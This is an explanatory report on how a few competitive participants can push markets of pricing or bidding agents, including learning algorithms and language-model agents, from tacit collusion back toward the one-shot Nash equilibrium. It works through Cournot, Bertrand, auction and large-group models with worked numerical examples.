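# How a few competitive participants can move a market of pricing or bidding agents toward the Nash equilibrium

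## Prices, bids and the one-shot Nash equilibrium

When the same few firms sell to the same customers week after week, they can end up charging well above what they would charge if they competed only once, even without communicating. Each firm passes up customers it could win today with a lower price because it expects its rivals to keep doing the same. Economists call this tacit collusion. Producers can do something similar by holding back output, and bidders by holding down their bids.

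This report examines the claim that a few competitive participants, perhaps only one, can pull the whole group back to the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Competition authorities already like to have such a firm in a market and call it a maverick, although *Maverick* (Engel and Ockenfels) finds little theory to justify the preference. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that sellers using pricing software are less able to keep prices high when they differ in patience or access to data. Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "compete" means and on what kept prices high in the first place.

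### Three games and their benchmarks

At a one-shot Nash equilibrium, no participant could gain by changing only its own choice in a game played once. The joint-monopoly level is the set of choices that maximizes the participants' combined profit, which is what a single owner of all the firms would pick. Tacit collusion produces prices or bids between these two levels.

In the Bertrand game, sellers set prices simultaneously, and buyers then choose what to buy and from whom. If the goods are identical and every seller has the same unit cost, the Nash price equals that cost, because at any higher price some seller could gain by undercutting its rivals by a cent and taking every customer. This special case is why people often take "competitive price" to mean "no profit". Most goods are not perfect substitutes, though, so a seller can charge slightly more than its rivals and still keep some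 customers, which makes the Nash price higher than cost.

A market that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built for an experiment with language models gives the numbers. Four sellers each have a unit cost of 1, and demand has the "logit" form, in which a seller's share of buyers falls smoothly as its price rises:

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (Σ_j e^((2 − p_j)/0.25) + 1)

Here p_i is seller i's price and q_i is the quantity it sells. The 2 represents product quality, the 0.25 represents how different the products are, and the 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. At the Nash price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 per period, and fewer than 2% of customers buy nothing. A fully competitive seller in this market therefore charges a third more than its cost. At the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, each seller earns 0.20, about two and a half times as much, and nearly a quarter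 of customers buy nothing. With two sellers instead of four, the Nash price would be about 1.47.

In the Cournot game, producers choose quantities, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two producers have a unit cost of 10 and the price is 100 minus their combined output. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. Their combined profit is highest when each makes 22.5 units, which raises the price to 55 and each producer's profit to 1,012.50. Collusion here means producing less than the Nash quantity, and the Nash price is again above cost.

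In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so restraint means bidding low, whereas for sellers it means pricing high. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reviews earlier work on learning bidders, including a version in which two bidders place the same value on the item and both know it. Competition then leaves them almost nothing at the Nash equilibrium. If the item is worth 10 to each, bids go up in steps of ten cents and a coin toss settles ties, both bid 9.80 or more. If they could hold each other to the minimum bid, each would win half the time and keep nearly the whole 10 when it won. Bidders who know only their own value do better at the Nash equilibrium. If there are two of them, and their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, each bids half its value and keeps the other half when it wins.

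### What repetition changes

If the four sellers in Lee's market competed only once, none would have a reason to charge 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each of theirs to 0.08. If they compete again the next week, however, the other three can respond. The economist James Friedman described the simplest response, a trigger strategy, in 1971. Every seller charges the high price until one departs from it, and from then on they all charge the Nash price. The undercutter earns more in one period, but less in every later period, than it would have earned if everyone had kept charging the high price.

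Whether that deters anyone depends on the discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a participant values next period's profit relative to this period's. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works through the case of identical goods. Two sellers who share a collusive profit π each earn π/2 per period, which is worth π/(2(1 − δ)) in total. A seller who undercuts earns all of π once and nothing afterwards, so keeping the high price is at least as profitable when δ is 1/2 or more. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting, so the threshold rises. For n sellers it is 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 3/4 for four.

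When sellers still earn a profit at the Nash equilibrium, the punishment is milder, but undercutting usually earns less too. Keppo and colleagues give the threshold in this case as (D − C)/(D − N), where D is the profit from one period of undercutting, C the collusive profit and N the Nash profit. With Lee's figures, the threshold is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. A slightly smaller price cut, to about 1.61, is the most profitable undercut in that market and raises the threshold to about 0.56. That is well below the 3/4 that four sellers of identical goods would need, because an undercutter in this market cannot take every customer.

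The folk theorem generalises the argument. If the participants are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any feasible set of average profits in which each participant earns more than the minimum the others could force on it. Charging the joint-monopoly price for ever can be an equilibrium, as can charging the Nash price for ever, and there are many others in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which equilibrium a given industry will reach. A few participants might therefore move the group from one equilibrium to another without any change in costs or demand.

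The same logic applies to the other two games, with some changes. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a producer gains less by deviating from a collusive quantity than a seller does by deviating from a collusive price, but also that the producer can soften the resulting punishment by adjusting its own output. They therefore do not say which game sustains collusion more easily. In auctions, sealed bids give bidders less information than open bidding does, unless the auctioneer publishes the bids afterwards.

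### Four ways of being competitive

The easiest kind of competitive participant to describe is a seller that charges the Nash price every period, whatever the others do. Other sellers cannot change its price by threatening it or by patiently keeping their own prices high.

A best-response agent adjusts to its rivals, each period picking the choice that would have earned the most against their last choices, so it plays the Nash level only once they do. In Lee's market, if the other three sellers charge 2.05, it charges about 1.61, far below their price but also far above the Nash price of 1.33. In the two-producer example, if its rival holds output down to 22.5, it produces 33.75, more than the Nash quantity of 30. Price games and quantity games generally differ in this way (economists speak of strategic complements and strategic substitutes). A best-response agent therefore follows rivals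 part of the way up when they keep prices high, but produces more when they restrict output.

The impatient participant has a low discount factor (δ). It understands the threat but cares too little about the future to be deterred. Under a plain trigger strategy with equal shares, one such seller is enough to end collusion, because the threshold applies to every seller separately. But the others can sometimes keep it colluding by giving it a larger share of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider three sellers of identical goods, two of them patient. If the patient sellers have a δ of 0.8, each will keep colluding with as little as 20% of the market, which leaves up to 60% for the third. With that share, the third will collude if its δ is at least 0.4, whereas with equal shares it would need a δ of at least 2/3. Sellers who cannot communicate may never find such a split.

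Some participants will give up some of their own profit to beat their rivals. Engel and Ockenfels call such people rivalistic. They sorted participants by how they divided money in a separate task, and found that the rivalistic ones also bid more aggressively in a laboratory market. Rivalistic participants can push a market past the Nash level. Suppose one of the two Cournot producers cares only about the gap between its own profit and its rival's. It then makes 45 units whatever the rival does. If the rival responds with its own most profitable quantity, the price drops to 32.50, below the Nash price of 40. Two producers of this kind would drive the price down to cost.

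### High prices without collusion

Researchers usually compare markets using the collusion index, which is average profit minus Nash profit, divided by joint-monopoly profit minus Nash profit. It is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at joint monopoly. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about 0.49. The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, they would lose so many buyers that each would earn about 0.034. The index would then be about −0.40, even though the price would be far higher than a cartel would charge. Some studies avoid this problem by computing the index from prices, but the two versions are not interchangeable.

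Neither version can show why prices are high. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards keeping the price up and penalizes departing from it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 experiment with pricing algorithms set off much of the later work, as saying that without such a scheme, high prices may simply come from "a failure to optimize". Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the term more broadly, for any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) relays other researchers' argument for the broad usage, which is that high prices harm consumers whatever the reasons behind them. Those reasons still matter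 for working out what would bring the price down, so it helps to keep two terms. A supra-competitive price is any price above the Nash level, and tacit collusion is the narrower case in which repeated interaction sustains the extra profit.

*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) shows that sellers can reach collusive prices without planning to punish each other for price cuts. In its model, two sellers estimate demand from past data by ordinary statistical methods and maximise only their current profit. Their prices tend toward the competitive level in the long run, but occasionally both jump to collusive levels and stay there until a period of price-cutting brings them back down.

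Calvano and colleagues studied a harder case, in which pairs of sellers used Q-learning. Each seller's software keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation and increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. The pairs settled on high prices. When one seller was forced to undercut for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both climbed back, which looks very much like punishment and forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and got the same pattern, with prices on average two-thirds of the way from Nash to monopoly. They then switched learning off and tested the trained sellers. When they forced a seller to raise its price, its partner also responded with a cut in 960 of the pairs. When they matched the sellers with a scripted opponent that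 followed a trigger strategy, 77% undercut it within four periods and set off permanent punishment. The best possible plan against each seller's actual partner would have earned 17.5% more on average, but the sellers never found it because they had stopped experimenting.

Whether to call the original result collusion remains open. A one-period undercut is unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, so retaliation has some effect, and Calvano and colleagues regard the behaviour as genuine collusion. The audit also covers only one simple learning method, two sellers and fifteen possible prices, and language models may behave differently. When Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set higher prices, which suggests that expected retaliation is at least part of the cause. For electricity markets, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity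 Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) proposes several criteria for tacit collusion instead of a single comparison of profits with the Nash level.

In the Q-learning audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took sellers from different pairs, all trained in the same way, and matched them with each other. Their price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, even though the new partners had priced just as high in their original pairs. Prices fell because each seller had adapted to its original partner. A price drop after a competitive seller enters such a market may therefore have little to do with that seller's competitiveness. Experimenters can check this only by also testing a newcomer that does not compete.

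## How many competitive firms it takes in textbook markets

Textbook models avoid that difficulty because they let us fix how every firm behaves and replace cooperative firms with competitive ones, one at a time. The number of competitive firms needed depends heavily on the kind of market. Two competitive producers out of five remove most of collusion's effect on the price. One competitive seller of a distinctive product removes much less of it, and one firm that undercuts the others in a market for identical goods can take every customer while barely changing the price.

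### Producers who choose quantities

Suppose five producers have the same constant unit cost, and the margin (price minus unit cost) equals 1 minus their total output. Cooperative producers maximize their combined profit by making 0.1 units each, or 0.5 in total. The margin is then 0.5, and each earns 0.05. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 0.167 units, the margin is 0.167, and each earns 0.028.

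Now let k of the five best-respond while the others keep making 0.1 whatever happens. The cooperators' output leaves a margin of 0.5 + 0.1k, minus whatever the competitive producers make. If the other competitive producers each make q, the remaining one earns most by making half of what they leave, which is (0.5 + 0.1k − (k − 1)q)/2. At the resting point it makes q as well, so

q = (0.5 + 0.1k)/(k + 1)

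The margin comes out at the same number.

| Competitive producers | Margin | Gap to Nash closed | Profit of each cooperator | Profit of each competitive producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.050 | – |
| 1 | 0.300 | 60% | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 80% | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 90% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 96% | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 100% | – | 0.028 |

The first competitive producer has such a large effect because it triples its output, from 0.1 to 0.3. For every unit the cooperators withhold, k best-responding producers together add k/(k + 1) of a unit, which is half a unit when k = 1 and two-thirds when k = 2.

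In a market of n producers, k competitive ones close k/(k + 1) times (n + 1)/n of the gap. The second factor is close to 1 in a large market, so the number of competitive producers matters far more than their proportion. One competitive producer closes about half the gap even with 99 cooperative rivals, but it would have to make more than 25 times its Nash output, which few real firms could do. A producer that makes only its Nash output closes 1/n of the gap, which is 20% in a market of five and 1% in a market of a hundred.

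With one competitive producer in the market, each of the four cooperators earns 0.030, slightly more than the Nash profit of 0.028, so they have some reason to keep cooperating. With two, each of the three remaining cooperators earns 0.023, less than if everyone competed, so their restraint might not last.

Best-response agents do not always reach the resting points in the table. Suppose all five firms start at an output of 0.1, and three of them best-respond simultaneously to what they saw last period. The three all jump to 0.3, which pushes the price below cost. They then cut back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats forever. If they adjust one after another instead, they settle at the level in the table.

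### The 80% rule

The cooperators in the table keep their output fixed, whereas a cartel would adjust its output in response to the outsiders. In *Losses from Merger* (1980, published in a journal in 1983), Salant, Switzer and Reynolds asked when such a cartel earns more than its members would by competing. They treated the cartel as a single producer with several plants. Like every other producer, it takes its rivals' output as given.

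If k of the n firms stay outside the cartel, there are k + 1 independent producers, because the cartel acts as one. In the market above, each produces 1/(k + 2) and earns 1/(k + 2)². If all n firms competed instead, the cartel's n − k members would together earn (n − k)/(n + 1)² at the Nash equilibrium. With five firms and one outsider, the cartel's four members earn 1/9 in total either way, so they gain nothing by colluding. With two outsiders, the cartel's three members earn 0.0625 in total, less than the 0.0833 they would earn by competing.

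In general the cartel breaks even when its share of the firms is

(2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/(2n)

The required share is lowest at n = 5, where it is exactly 0.8. A cartel of fewer than 80% of the firms therefore always loses money by restraining itself, and the required share is higher in larger markets. Rearranging the formula shows that a cartel profits only if there are fewer than √(n + 1.25) − 1.5 outsiders, which is at most one in a market of ten firms and eight in a market of a hundred.

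A cartel can earn less than its members did before colluding, even though it could still produce their old combined output. Salant and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in profit into two parts. In the five-firm market with two outsiders, the three members together earn 0.083 before they collude. If the outsiders did not react, cutting the members' combined output from 0.5 to 0.33 would raise that to 0.111. But the outsiders expand from 0.33 to 0.5, and after both sides have adjusted, the cartel earns only 0.0625. Returning to its old output would help the cartel only if the outsiders also returned to theirs, and a cartel that takes their output as given has no reason to do so first.

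A cartel that foresaw the outsiders' reaction, and could commit to an output before they chose theirs, would never lose. It would produce 0.5 however many outsiders there were. In the five-firm market with two outsiders, the cartel's three members already produce 0.5 between them at the Nash equilibrium, so they gain nothing by restricting output. In a market of a hundred firms, such a cartel could profit with 51 members, although the gain would be negligible. A cartel that takes outsiders' output as given needs 92. The 80% rule therefore depends on how well the cartel anticipates its rivals, and Salant and colleagues acknowledge that many economists doubt firms sophisticated enough to merge would be naive enough afterwards to take outsiders' output as given.

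The rule also assumes linear demand and constant unit costs. If unit costs rise with output, outsiders may expand less, which helps the cartel. The rule covers only whether restraint is profitable for the members as a group, and a profitable cartel must still stop its members from cheating.

### Outsiders who live off the cartel

An outsider earns more than any cartel member. With ten producers and nine of them in the cartel, each member earns about 0.012, up from 0.008 at the Nash equilibrium, while the outsider earns 0.111, nine times as much as a member. The outsider lowers the margin from 0.50 to 0.33, but the cartel remains profitable. The outsider has no incentive to lower the margin further, because it does best when the other nine keep colluding without it.

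Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues modelled a related case in 1983, which Lee summarises, where a cartel sets the price and a "competitive fringe" of firms accepts it. Each fringe firm produces until the next unit would cost as much to make as it sells for, and it earns more than a cartel member because it does not restrict its output.

A numerical example shows how such a cartel can survive. Ten firms each have a cost of q²/2 for making q units, so each additional unit costs more than the last, and buyers want 100 − 10p units at price p. If all ten firms take the price as given, the price settles at 5 and each earns 12.50. This price-taking benchmark is slightly more competitive than the one-shot Nash equilibrium. If all ten collude, the price is 6.67 and each earns 16.67. If one firm leaves, the cartel's most profitable price is 6.27. The nine members then earn 15.67 each and the outsider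 earns 19.65.

Because leaving pays, more members leave until only three remain, each earning 12.79. If one of these left, it would earn 12.75, because the remaining two would set a lower price. The seven outsiders earn 13.08 each and would earn only 13.02 by joining. The cartel is therefore stable, but its price is 5.12, barely above 5. Collusion persists, but the outsiders have removed 93% of its effect on the price. The cartel does better here than under the 80% rule because it anticipates the outsiders' reaction and rising costs limit how far each outsider will expand.

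### Sellers of different products

When sellers choose prices, an undercutter has less effect on the general price level. Take two sellers whose products differ somewhat. Each has a unit cost of 1 and sells

10 − 2p + r

units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Keppo and colleagues use demand of this form in their model. A seller's profit is (p − 1)(10 − 2p + r), which is highest when p = 3 + r/4. Two sellers who both follow this formula end up charging 4, the Nash price, and earn 18 each. The joint-monopoly price is 5.50, at which each earns 20.25.

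If one seller holds its price at 5.50, the other's best response is 4.375. The undercutter then earns 22.78, while the cooperator earns 15.19, which is less than it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. The average price falls from 5.50 to 4.94, closing 37.5% of the gap to Nash. Weighted by units sold, the average is 4.75, which closes half the gap, because more buyers choose the cheaper product.

The equivalent experiment with quantities has a much larger effect. In the earlier two-producer example, a best-responder facing a rival that holds output to 22.5 brings the price down from 55 to 43.75, three-quarters of the way to the Nash price of 40. The results differ because the competitive firm reacts to its rival, which strengthens the effect with quantities and weakens it with prices. A firm that instead stuck to its Nash price or quantity would close exactly half the gap in either market,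 using the plain average for prices.

So far the cooperator has kept its price fixed. If it starts best-responding too, it replies to 4.375 with 4.09, the first seller replies with 4.02, and the next reply is within a cent of 4. Each reply removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 4. One competitive seller can therefore bring this market to the Nash equilibrium, but only if its conduct leads the other to start best-responding as well.

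If the cooperator knows that its rival will always best-respond, its most profitable steady price is an intermediate one, about 4.21. The rival then charges 4.05, and the cooperator earns 18.08 and the rival 18.65. Both earn slightly more than at the Nash equilibrium, and the average price stays a little above 4. When firms choose quantities instead, the same foresight pushes the price below the Nash level. In the two-producer example, a producer that knows its rival will best-respond expands to 45 units, as much as the rivalistic producer made.

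With more sellers, a lone undercutter has even less effect on the average price. In Lee's four-seller market, one best-responder would charge 1.61 and close only 16% of the gap in the average price. Two would charge about 1.44 each and close 42% of it, and three would close 71%. In a quantity market with four producers, one, two and three best-responders would close 63%, 83% and 94% of the gap.

But the average posted price understates what customers gain. The lone undercutter in Lee's market sells to nearly 60% of all potential customers, so the average price buyers pay closes about 40% of the gap. With two undercutters, it closes about 77%. Each remaining cooperator then sells to only 4% of potential customers and earns half its Nash profit, and a firm in that position seems very unlikely to hold out for long.

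### Identical goods and auctions

Suppose five sellers of identical goods have a unit cost of 4, and 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 10 for it. If all five charge 10, each serves 20 buyers and earns 120. If one of them cuts its price to 9.99, all 100 buyers switch to it, so it earns 599 and the other four earn nothing.

As long as the other four stay at 10, the undercutter has no reason to charge less than 9.99, so buyers save only a cent. But a second competitive seller can take the whole market by charging 9.98, and the first can then answer with 9.97, and so on until the price is within a cent of cost. The second competitor may be another firm that never cooperated, or a former cooperator that has decided to undercut in response.

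Reaching the Nash price can take a long time if each firm best-responds to the last price it saw. The price needs about 600 one-cent cuts to fall from 10 to 4, which takes more than eleven years if one seller changes its price each week. A seller that went straight to the Nash price would alone bring the market price down to cost in one step, but it would earn no profit. One competitive seller is therefore enough here only if it charges the Nash price for some reason other than profit.

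A first-price auction works the same way. Suppose five bidders each value an item at 10, and all bid the minimum of 10 cents. If bids rise in ten-cent steps and one bidder starts to compete, that bidder can win every time by bidding 20 cents, so the auctioneer's revenue hardly changes. Two competitive bidders push the price close to 10, as in the earlier two-bidder example.

The rise is more gradual when bidders know only their own values. Suppose the five bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, cooperators bid next to nothing, and the k competitive bidders play the Nash equilibrium for k bidders. Each competitive bidder then bids a fraction (k − 1)/k of its value, and the average winning bid is 10(k − 1)/(k + 1). With one competitive bidder, that average is practically zero. With two it is 3.33, half of the 6.67 reached when all five compete, and with three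 it is 5.

Limited capacity weakens undercutters further. If each of the five sellers in the 100-buyer market can supply at most 30 units, an undercutter at 9.99 sells 30 units and earns about 180, while the four cooperators share the other 70 buyers and earn 105 each. The cooperators lose an eighth of their profit instead of all of it, so they may prefer to tolerate the undercutter. A second and a third undercutter can also sell their full 30 units at 9.99, because together the three supply only 90 of the 100 buyers, so none of them has a reason to go lower. Even with three competitive sellers out of five, the price most buyers pay falls by only one cent.

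Four undercutters can supply more than the buyers demand, so they begin to cut prices against each other, but the price still does not reach cost. If the other three sell all they can, 10 buyers are left, and a seller can earn about 60 by charging them just under 10. Selling 30 units would earn as much at a price of 6, so the seller will not go below 6. For competition to push the price all the way to cost, the competitive sellers must be able to supply every buyer even without one of their number. That takes all five sellers when each has a capacity of 30, three when each has a capacity of 50, and two only when each can supply the whole market.

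David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if firms first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price, the result can be the same as in the Cournot quantity game. The quantity results above may therefore describe industries in which competitive firms have time to build new plants, whereas the 30-unit example describes what they can do before those plants are built.

### Who moves whom

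Much of the difference between these markets comes from s, the amount by which a firm's best response changes when its rival's choice changes by one unit. With two firms, a best-responder facing a rival that always cooperates closes a fraction (1 − s)/2 of the gap in average price or total output. That fraction is 75% in the quantity example, where s is −1/2, and 37.5% in the market with different products, where s is 1/4. With identical goods, the undercutter follows its rival's price almost cent for cent, so s is nearly 1 and the fraction is nearly zero.

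Choices are strategic substitutes when s is negative and strategic complements when it is positive. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied how this distinction affects groups whose members differ in how well they reason, beginning with *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985). In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), which concerns whole economies, they found that naive members have a disproportionate effect on the outcome under complements, because sophisticated members anticipate what the naive ones will do and have reason to move in the same direction. Under substitutes, sophisticated members have reason to move the opposite way and offset the naive ones, as the competitive producers did when they replaced withheld output.

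Under complements, a seller that keeps its price fixed pulls responsive sellers toward that price, whether it is competitive or cooperative. A seller that best-responds to a rival fixed at 5.50 raises its price from 4 to 4.375, but if the rival is fixed at 4, both end up at 4. The later *Responders versus Non-responders* (1991) therefore gives a more useful distinction for markets than the rule people often cite, that a rational minority wins under substitutes and loses under complements. The second half of that rule is too simple for markets because it assumes that the majority does not react.

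Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a self-regarding minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the cooperative majority an incentive to copy it. A cooperative minority can likewise produce a cooperative outcome by giving a self-regarding majority an incentive to cooperate.

In the worked examples, a competitive firm gives the others more reason to compete in the price market with different products, and less in the five-producer market. In the price market, a cooperator whose rival also charges 5.50 could gain 2.53 by undercutting. Once the rival has cut to 4.375, the cooperator could gain 3.96 by cutting too, which is over 50% more. In the five-producer market, a cooperator could gain 0.04 by best-responding when the other four cooperate, but only 0.01 once one of them has expanded to 0.3. Two competitive producers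 still close 80% of the gap without the others' help, while a competitive seller in a price market depends much more on others copying it.

Experiments give mixed results on whether people do copy. Potters and Suetens (2006), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, had pairs of people play games with a fixed number of rounds and found significantly more cooperation under complements. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, removed the fixed end and found that first-round choices were more cooperative under substitutes. They attribute this to risk, since a lone cooperator loses less under substitutes. The two-firm examples above fit that explanation, since a lone cooperator whose rival plays the Nash level earns 6% less than the Nash profit in the quantity market and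 25% less in the price market.

Mermer and colleagues report that the early advantage of substitutes did not last, because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves. Both experiments used pairs, so each player had only one other person's moves to react to. In a larger group, a cooperative seller may see one rival cut its price while several others hold theirs, and must then decide which to follow.

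## A theorem on large groups with a few members who always compete

In a group of hundreds, a cooperator who meets a competitive member often cannot tell whether that member has stopped cooperating or would never have cooperated. Economists have mostly studied this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but if only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting corresponds to undercutting, and both players defect at the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

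### Cooperation among strangers

Suppose 100 people play this game repeatedly, each round with a randomly chosen partner whose identity they never learn. The victim of a defection therefore cannot retaliate against the defector in particular. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Michihiro Kandori, 1992) shows that such a group can still keep cooperating if defection is contagious. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who defects or meets a defector then defects in every later round. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so a single defection leads nearly all 100 players to defect within about ten rounds. A patient player therefore keeps cooperating, because defecting would gain them 1 once and lose them years of cooperation.

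The weak point is that players may not spread the punishment. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that a player who meets a defector in the first round knows that very few others can be defecting yet, so it may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the contagion. Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, but the loss he had to assume becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

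*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed this requirement by softening the punishment. After each round, a public random draw determines whether everyone returns to cooperating, regardless of past defections. With the right probability of a reset, the punishment is severe enough to deter a first defection but mild enough that players will carry it out. Resets also let the group recover from occasional mistakes.

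Amnesties do not help against a player who defects every round, because that player restarts the contagion after each one. Pei adds that someone who believes the group contains many such players may see no point in cooperating, even right after an amnesty. Ellison warned that if one player were "crazy" and always defected, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation". *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from this remark.

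### Copying a player who never cooperates

Ellison's remark concerns only one kind of strategy, so it doesn't rule out that a cleverer one could work despite permanent defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under conditions they specify, no strategy can in a large enough group.

The group has N players of two types. Rational players maximise their discounted payoffs. The rest, which economists call commitment types and this section calls fixed players, always take one particular action, such as defecting, whatever happens. Players can't see each other's types, but they know the probability of each possible number of fixed players. The game is anonymous, meaning a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. Examples are the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and the Cournot game, in which rivals affect a player's payoff only through their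 total output. Players may observe everything the others do or almost nothing.

Now suppose a rational player copies a fixed player for the whole game. If the group contains n real fixed players, everyone else sees what they would have seen if it contained n + 1 and nobody had copied, so they respond the same way. If n and n + 1 fixed players are about equally likely, the others cannot punish the copier without also punishing the whole group almost as often when nobody has copied.

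Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how detectable the copying is by Δ, a number between 0 and 1. Δ is the largest amount by which copying can change the probability that the number of apparent fixed players falls in a given set of values. Suppose there are 100 players, each with an independent 10% chance of being fixed, and the rational players agree to punish everyone whenever ten or more players appear to be fixed. A rational player then faces a 54% chance of punishment if it follows the agreement and a 67% chance if it copies a fixed player. Δ is the difference, 0.13, because no other rule based on the count would detect the copying better.

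When players' types are independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of fixed players among the others. In a large group with one fixed player expected, it is about 1/e, or 0.37. When the expected number n is larger, Δ is about 1/√(2πn), which is 0.13 for n = 10 and 0.04 for n = 100. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of fixed players "smooth" if Δ shrinks to zero as the group grows. This happens whenever each player has the same independent chance of being fixed, however small, and that chance doesn't change with group size.

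The next step turns this into a statement about payoffs, which the proof rescales to run from 0 to 1. Let q_n be the probability, for a rational player, that n of the others are fixed. Let R_n and F_n be the average payoffs of a rational player and a fixed player over the whole game when the group contains n fixed players. A rational player who follows its equilibrium strategy expects Σ q_n R_n. If it copies a fixed player, it expects Σ q_n F_(n+1), since there is now one more apparent fixed player. At an equilibrium copying cannot pay, so

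Σ q_n R_n ≥ Σ q_n F_(n+1)

The sum on the right differs from Σ q_n F_n only in that the probabilities have moved one place along. Since all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this can change the sum by at most Δ. It follows that

Σ q_n F_n − Σ q_n R_n ≤ Δ

In other words, fixed players can do at most Δ better than rational ones. (When n is 0 there is no fixed player to earn F_0, and the proof sets it to 1, the highest possible payoff.)

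### From payoffs to behaviour

The rest of the proof needs an action that Sugaya and Wolitzky call pairwise dominant. A player who takes it earns at least some amount c more than any player who takes a different action in the same round, whatever the rest of the group does. Defecting is pairwise dominant in the prisoner's dilemma above. A defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 2 and 0, so defecting earns 1 more in either case. When payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, c is about 1/3.

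Suppose the fixed players always take the pairwise dominant action. Each time a rational player does something else, it earns at least c less than the fixed players do. But its total shortfall cannot exceed Δ, so it can only rarely do something else. The share of the time that rational players spend on other actions, with later rounds counting for less, is at most

Δ(1 + c)/c

As Δ goes to zero, so does this share, and the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches what the group would earn if everyone always took the fixed players' action. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects almost all the time. The discount factor does not appear in the formula because the argument compares payoffs over the whole game. So, unlike in the folk theorem, more patience does not help the group cooperate.

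The formula also shows how large the group must be for the result to be informative. For the prisoner's dilemma above, if each player has a 10% chance of being fixed, the limits are as follows.

| Players | Fixed players expected | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.39 | no limit |
| 100 | 10 | 0.13 | 52% of the time |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.042 | 17% of the time |
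| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 5% of the time |

These are upper limits, and the real equilibria may involve much less cooperation. Still, the theorem places no restriction on a market of five firms, where Δ would be 0.66. The limit depends mainly on the expected number of fixed players. With 100 expected, it is about 16% for a million players and almost the same for 1,000. The number of competitive firms also mattered more than their proportion in the Cournot examples, but there they lowered the price by expanding. Here the fixed players matter because others can copy them without being punished.

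The argument also covers some price competition. In Lee's four-seller market, every seller's quantity has the same denominator, so the seller with the highest value of (p − 1)e^((2 − p)/0.25) earns the most in any period. That expression is highest at a price of 1.25, which is therefore the pairwise dominant price. This price is slightly below the four-seller Nash price of 1.33, but the Nash price falls toward 1.25 as more sellers enter. If the number of buyers grew with the number of sellers, and some sellers always charged 1.25, rational sellers in a very large version of this market would almost always charge 1.25 too.

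### Many producers in one market

In the Cournot game, the Nash quantity is not pairwise dominant, because all producers face the same price and one that makes more than the Nash quantity earns more than one that makes exactly that quantity. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore go back to the payoff comparison. They assume that fixed firms always make the Nash quantity, perhaps because they do not realise that the others are trying to collude, and that the distribution of fixed firms is smooth. They prove that total industry profit goes to zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the firms are.

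The demand used earlier, where the margin is 1 minus total output, illustrates the reasoning. At the joint-monopoly level, each of 100 firms makes 0.005 units and earns 0.0025. A firm that switched to the Nash quantity of about 0.0099 would earn 0.0049, nearly twice as much, if the others did not react. They can hardly react, because they would have great difficulty telling the switch from the presence of one more fixed firm.

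More generally, suppose N is large and average total output is Q. The average firm earns at most about (1 − Q)Q/N, while a firm that copies the fixed ones earns about (1 − Q)/N before the others react. The gap is (1 − Q)²/N. No fixed firm can earn more than about 1/N, so the others' reaction can reduce the copier's earnings by at most about Δ/N. At an equilibrium the gap cannot exceed this reduction, so (1 − Q)² is at most about Δ, and the average margin, 1 − Q, is at most about √Δ.

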